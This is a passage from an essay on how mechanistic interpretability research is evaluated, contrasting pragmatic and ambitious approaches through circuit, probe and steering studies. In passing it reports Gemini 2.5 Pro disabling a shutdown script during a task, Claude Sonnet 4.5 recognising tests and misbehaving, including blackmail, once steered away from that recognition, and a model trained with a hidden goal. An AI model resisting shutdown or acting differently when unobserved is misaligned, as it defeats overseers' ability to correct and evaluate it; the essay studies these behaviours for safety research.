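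The platform does not have a community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on having one. Barez and colleagues call both this proposal and the explanatory virtues "largely conceptual", although Barez, Lan and Oozeer are authors of both the survey and the proposal. The survey gives a more concrete protocol, with measures for five questions:

- Do the importance scores that a method assigns match the measured effects of interventions?
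- How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for?
- Do the findings survive a change of random seed, settings or wording?
- Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- Does the explanation help people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors?

Researchers would compare their method with simple baselines, such as random directions, and report all five results, including unfavourable ones. Barez and colleagues concede that other measures might be equally good, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that answering all five questions could require too many resources in large studies.

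### One circuit, several verdicts

The circuit for indirect object identification meets some of these standards much better than others. Lin and Liu included Wang and colleagues' paper on the circuit in their first audit. They found that it only partially discussed its assumptions, had no falsification test, and used a validation score as causal support. Under Lin and Liu's rule, Wang and colleagues would have had to list assumptions such as completeness and test them.

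This criticism seems too harsh. Wang and colleagues defined completeness, tested it, and reported that the circuit failed a search for the worst case. They also discovered the backup heads, which are this kind of dormant pathway. Lin and Liu object that the paper never addressed Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but Makelov and colleagues raised that concern a year after the paper first appeared. Lin and Liu also write that the team patched 10 heads, whereas the circuit has 26. Still, their rule would have usefully required the paper to discuss how the failed test affects its conclusion.

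The paper does much better by the principles of Hu and colleagues. Swapping the outputs of the S-inhibition heads tested their supposed role, and patching single paths tested how the heads are organised. The result on the fifth principle is mixed, because the circuit seems to be present across the GPT-2 models but not in the Pythia models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would probably rate this explanation as middling. It is causal and falsifiable, but it covers one narrow task and derives nothing from general laws. They also note that a circuit cannot always be faithful, complete and minimal at the same time. Adding backup heads makes this circuit more complete, but each may contribute very little. The circuit does contain induction heads, which they cite as an example of a component that helps explain many tasks.

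Lee and colleagues give criteria that are easy to apply to circuits, though they do not rate any themselves. The explanation is falsifiable, and it correctly predicted that repeating the other name would cause more errors. Its reproducibility is less certain. A researcher rechecked the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour survives. According to Lan and colleagues, this recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, less than the faithfulness test had suggested. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers and reported them in a comment on a blog post. Few readers of the paper would see them there, which is a good argument for the platform.

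The verdicts differ partly because Lin and Liu's rule concerns what authors write, whereas Hu and colleagues' principles concern what the experiments support. A reader who wants to know whether the heads do what Wang and colleagues claim will learn more from the swapping experiments and the recheck than from whether the paper has a section on assumptions.

### Can rules come too early?

Researchers who prefer to study networks by observation have reason to be wary of a field-wide rule. It would make Olah and Jermyn's worry about flawed measures more serious, because everyone would have to report the same measure and reviewers would reject papers that did badly on it.

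The field's history makes this a realistic worry. If a rule in 2022 had required researchers to rank circuits by faithfulness alone, they would have favoured an incomplete circuit. A later rule that relied on automatic descriptions would have led them to accept features from random networks. In both cases, researchers found the problem with a further test that the rule would not have required.

Some of the measures that Barez and colleagues suggest could also mislead. One is the share of the difference between two runs that a patch restores. If the runs score 2.9 and 3.0, and patching raises the lower score to 3.2, the patch has restored 0.3/0.1, or 300%, of the difference. They mention this weakness and cite a version that stays between 0 and 1, but someone has to notice such problems before a measure becomes compulsory.

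Lan and colleagues reply that waiting is also risky, because the field may grow too large and varied to organise later. They expect general methods such as activation patching to last, even if particular techniques are soon replaced. They want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they don't want a completed checklist to count as proof of quality. These precautions are sensible, but reviewers who are short of time may still treat guidelines as requirements.

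The worry applies least to Lin and Liu's rule, because it does not prescribe a measure. A researcher who describes a striking pattern of weights without making a causal claim would only have to say so. Requiring authors to disclose their assumptions seems safer than requiring particular scores while the field is still unsure what its measures track. The main danger is that disclosure becomes a formality. Lin and Liu supply templates and recognise that some authors will paste in a standard list without thinking, so they want reviewers to check whether the assumptions are substantive and whether the authors have said what would count against them.

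## Should the work be judged by understanding or by use?

A claim about a mechanism can be true and carefully tested but still be of no use. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its research by whether it helped with problems that matter for AI safety. Within days, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the goal that Nanda's team had dropped. The two approaches are known as pragmatic and ambitious interpretability.

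### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nanda's team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody can test a method on systems that don't exist yet, so the team works backwards from that aim. It picks an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. It then looks for a proxy task, a problem in a present-day model that resembles the goal and has a clear measure of success. A proxy task is good if solving it would change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the goal.

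The team first tries the methods that take the least effort and develops new ones only when those fail. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and the researchers ended the investigation without examining its activations.

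The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the activations on one prompt that suggested a test and on another that suggested a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model was running:

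h_new = h − c · (h_test − h_real),

where c sets the strength. The difference is called a steering vector. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did not provide a better direction than this single pair of prompts.

The 8% is hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 may behave worse when it believes that nobody is testing it, or the vector may contain something related to misbehaviour and cause it directly. Google DeepMind mentions the second possibility but doubts that it explains the result. However, several other steering vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, without making it resort to blackmail. Researchers can't simply pick the vector that produces the most misbehaviour, because the amount of misbehaviour is what they are trying to measure. They need to know what each vector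 does inside the model, so even this success for judging by use raises a question about mechanism.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The team had started to change its mind in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an experiment comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough.

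A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few features from an autoencoder is less able to do so. Smith and colleagues therefore expected the autoencoder probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, even if they did worse on familiar ones.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. The harmful prompts came from a standard set of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. They kept 1,014 similar prompts for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets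 and used jailbreaks and disguises not seen in training.

The AUROC score is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher total than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

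Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The ordinary probe ranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar prompts in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 20 for the probe trained on the reconstruction. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt.

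Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results on a wider range of datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they looked for an advantage from autoencoder probes in difficult settings and sometimes found one on a single dataset, but adding these probes to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong simple method.

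The harmful-request experiment could not have gone well for autoencoders, because a method that scores 0.999 leaves almost nothing to improve. They could at best have tied. Nor was the comparison entirely fair. An autoencoder feature for question marks had revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so the team cleaned the data before training either kind of probe. Without this help, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks and done worse on new prompts. (Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults with simpler methods too.)

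Nanda concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that a linear probe or a steering vector works better when researchers already know which concept they want. However, a good probe doesn't explain the model. The linear probe shows that Gemma's activations contain information about harmful intent, but not whether Gemma uses this information or how the model computes it.

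### Gao's case for understanding

Gao compares the pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing values as it runs. Each printout reveals a little, and the programmer may piece many of them together into a mistaken picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program's state directly, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks a mechanistic explanation would help most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest and that it is scheming and waiting for an opportunity.

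He also expects AGI to look very different from present models. Only people who know why a safety method works have a chance of predicting when it will stop working. For example, a future model might recognise tests in some way that the pair of prompts did not capture. The same steering procedure could then leave its behaviour unchanged, and the researchers might conclude that the model was safe.

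Gao cites simpler circuits and stricter tests of them as evidence that full understanding is getting closer. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, not counting any MLPs. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons.

Gao's team uses a stricter test than Wang and colleagues did. Both replace activations in the network outside the circuit with averages, but Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template, so the averages still carry information such as the fact that a name belongs in a certain position. Gao's team averages over the whole range of training text, which removes this information, so the circuit has to supply it.

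These circuits come from transformers that his team trained specially, on Python code. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described them in November 2025. After each step of gradient descent, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each task, the team then removed as many components as it could while keeping the error below a fixed limit.

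One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the kind of mark from the second neuron. A person can check this account connection by connection.

Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in ordinary models with a similar overall error. This comparison measures progress better than the contrast between 1,664 channels and half a dozen, which involves different tasks and networks.

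A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed size, a model with more zero weights makes more errors. Larger models balance ability and simplicity better, but Gao's team had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao accepts that the method cannot reach the largest models by itself. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to learn from it how to explain the next one. His team has also tried to link sparse models to existing ones, so that a circuit in the sparse model would explain behaviour in the existing model.

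Even within these models, neurons picked at random are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. A person may be unable to fully understand a large model, if that means being able to answer any question about it. To be certain of an answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer.

### Which measures to trust

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that a field needs feedback, but he would measure the explanations themselves, by how small and faithful they are and how much of a network they cover. He points out that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures proposed so far, which leaves plenty of room for progress.

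Nanda's team at Google DeepMind distrusts such measures because of its work on autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. The numbers improved, but the team learned little about whether the technique was any good. A perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant. The team would therefore judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks.

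A 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues supports this distrust. It found that, on artificial data, an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the variation and still miss most of the true features. Circuit size could mislead similarly, since a smaller version of the GPT-2 circuit scored well while leaving out heads that the network uses. Gao's stricter replacement makes such omissions easier to detect but doesn't guarantee that researchers will find them.

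Success on a task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches lies only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test where every lie comes with such an admission, yet miss every strategic lie. The team recommends repeatedly asking how the task might differ from the real goal. This is sensible advice, but it depends on the researchers thinking of the right difference.

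### Would Darwin have received credit?

The same disagreement had come up earlier among people who prefer mathematical theories. A commenter with a background in mathematics responded to *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview of the Alignment Research Center's plans, by criticising how much ARC was building on heuristic arguments. The commenter later quoted ARC's side as writing that mechanistic interpretability had yielded "very little in the way of beating baselines at downstream tasks".

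The commenter accepted this but thought practical use was the wrong test. By that standard, Darwin would have earned no credit until someone used his theory to breed better crops, and Einstein none for relativity until the atomic bomb. The commenter would ask instead whether researchers understand the inside of networks better than before, or have made falsifiable predictions that follow from some principle, and so counted the rough accounts of how networks copy text and do arithmetic, and the evidence for superposition, as progress.

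Another participant disputed the last example, arguing that anyone might have guessed, without examining a model's internals, that its neurons each do several things and that it represents more things than it has dimensions. If so, observing this adds little. The objection applies the idea of a baseline to understanding, since it gives a finding more weight if informed people would not have guessed it.

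A commenter on the DeepMind post extends the historical argument, saying that researchers who pursue only work with a foreseeable benefit will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argues, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The Google DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to work that way, but thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. The team also admits that it can't easily tell how many people are really working on full reverse-engineering.

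These examples are a good argument against requiring every finding to be immediately useful, but a weaker one against the standard Nanda's team proposes, which also accepts a correct prediction as evidence of understanding. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lies at the bottom of a tube nearly a foot long, and predicted that a moth existed with a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903. The prediction had no practical use, but anyone could check it without accepting Darwin's theory. Nanda's team similarly says that researchers should not validate a finding purely in the terms of interpretability. It gives little weight to a report that a feature "represents" test awareness, and more to a demonstration that steering with a vector changes how often a model blackmails someone.

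Researchers still differ over what to study. Nanda's team wants predictions about safety-relevant matters, preferably in recent models, and wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It holds work on small models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because their quirks may not generalise. Gao wants to start with models small enough to explain completely. Lindsey's team explores new models out of curiosity and uses tasks mainly as a final check, since choosing a task at the start might have kept it from finding anything unexpected.

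### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can test understanding directly when someone else already knows the answer. In one experiment that Google DeepMind praises, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. The task is useful, and nobody can complete it without learning something about the model. But the colleagues had access to the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task was searching text well. A real hidden goal might leave no such documents.

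*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of a name. The best circuit methods either estimated each connection's effect on the output or learned by gradient descent which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was the best method for locating variables, a task on which features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons.

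Distributed alignment search learns from examples of the target variable, while an autoencoder learns its features without a specified target. The advantage of distributed alignment search is therefore similar to the linear probe's, and does not show which method would be better at discovering a variable nobody had suspected.

The benchmark also has known answers for only some of its models. It includes a small model trained to contain a specified circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right parts. Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary language models, so Mueller and colleagues have to score methods by how faithfully the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. To locate a variable, they start from a proposed algorithm. If several algorithms fit the same model, a good score for one does not rule out the others.

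Benchmarks like these can settle whether a method recovers structure that someone put into a network or its data. Failing such a test is a serious problem for a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a network trained in the usual way, whose structure might be messier.

### Formal and empirical work on both sides

It would be easy to assume that mathematicians want understanding and experimenters want results. The work itself doesn't divide that way:

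| | Judged mainly by understanding | Judged mainly by use |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Proofs that compare rival accounts of how networks combine permutations | The Alignment Research Center's estimates of a network's behaviour, which have to match or beat sampling |
| Empirical | Circuits in sparse transformers | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it no longer recognises tests |

The proofs about permutations had no practical purpose, since one can check those networks by running every input. They were valuable as a test of the explanations.

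The Alignment Research Center has the practical aim of estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic, and it tests its mathematics against the simplest available method. A method minimalist could accept that test regardless of the theory's elegance. Google DeepMind says it would welcome complex methods, including singular learning theory, if they verifiably worked.

The results of 2026 do not all favour one approach. Korznikov and colleagues strengthened the case against judging autoencoders by reconstruction. The Alignment Research Center's long-term theoretical programme produced an algorithm that clearly beat sampling, a simple baseline, on shallow random networks, but the organisation still has to extend the method to trained networks. Gurnee and colleagues swapped hidden concepts in Claude, and their experiments count as understanding by the standard of the commenter who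 invoked Darwin and as a validated prediction by the standard of Nanda's team.

None of these studies tests Gao's central claim, that people who understand a mechanism will be better at foreseeing when a safety method fails. One could test it by giving two teams the same model and steering vector, but letting only one team study the circuit that the vector acts on. Both teams would then predict whether the vector still works after further training. If the team that studied the circuit predicted no better than the other, Nanda's team would have a strong reason to keep using simple methods. If it predicted much better, the experiment would show that understanding is useful on a proxy task.
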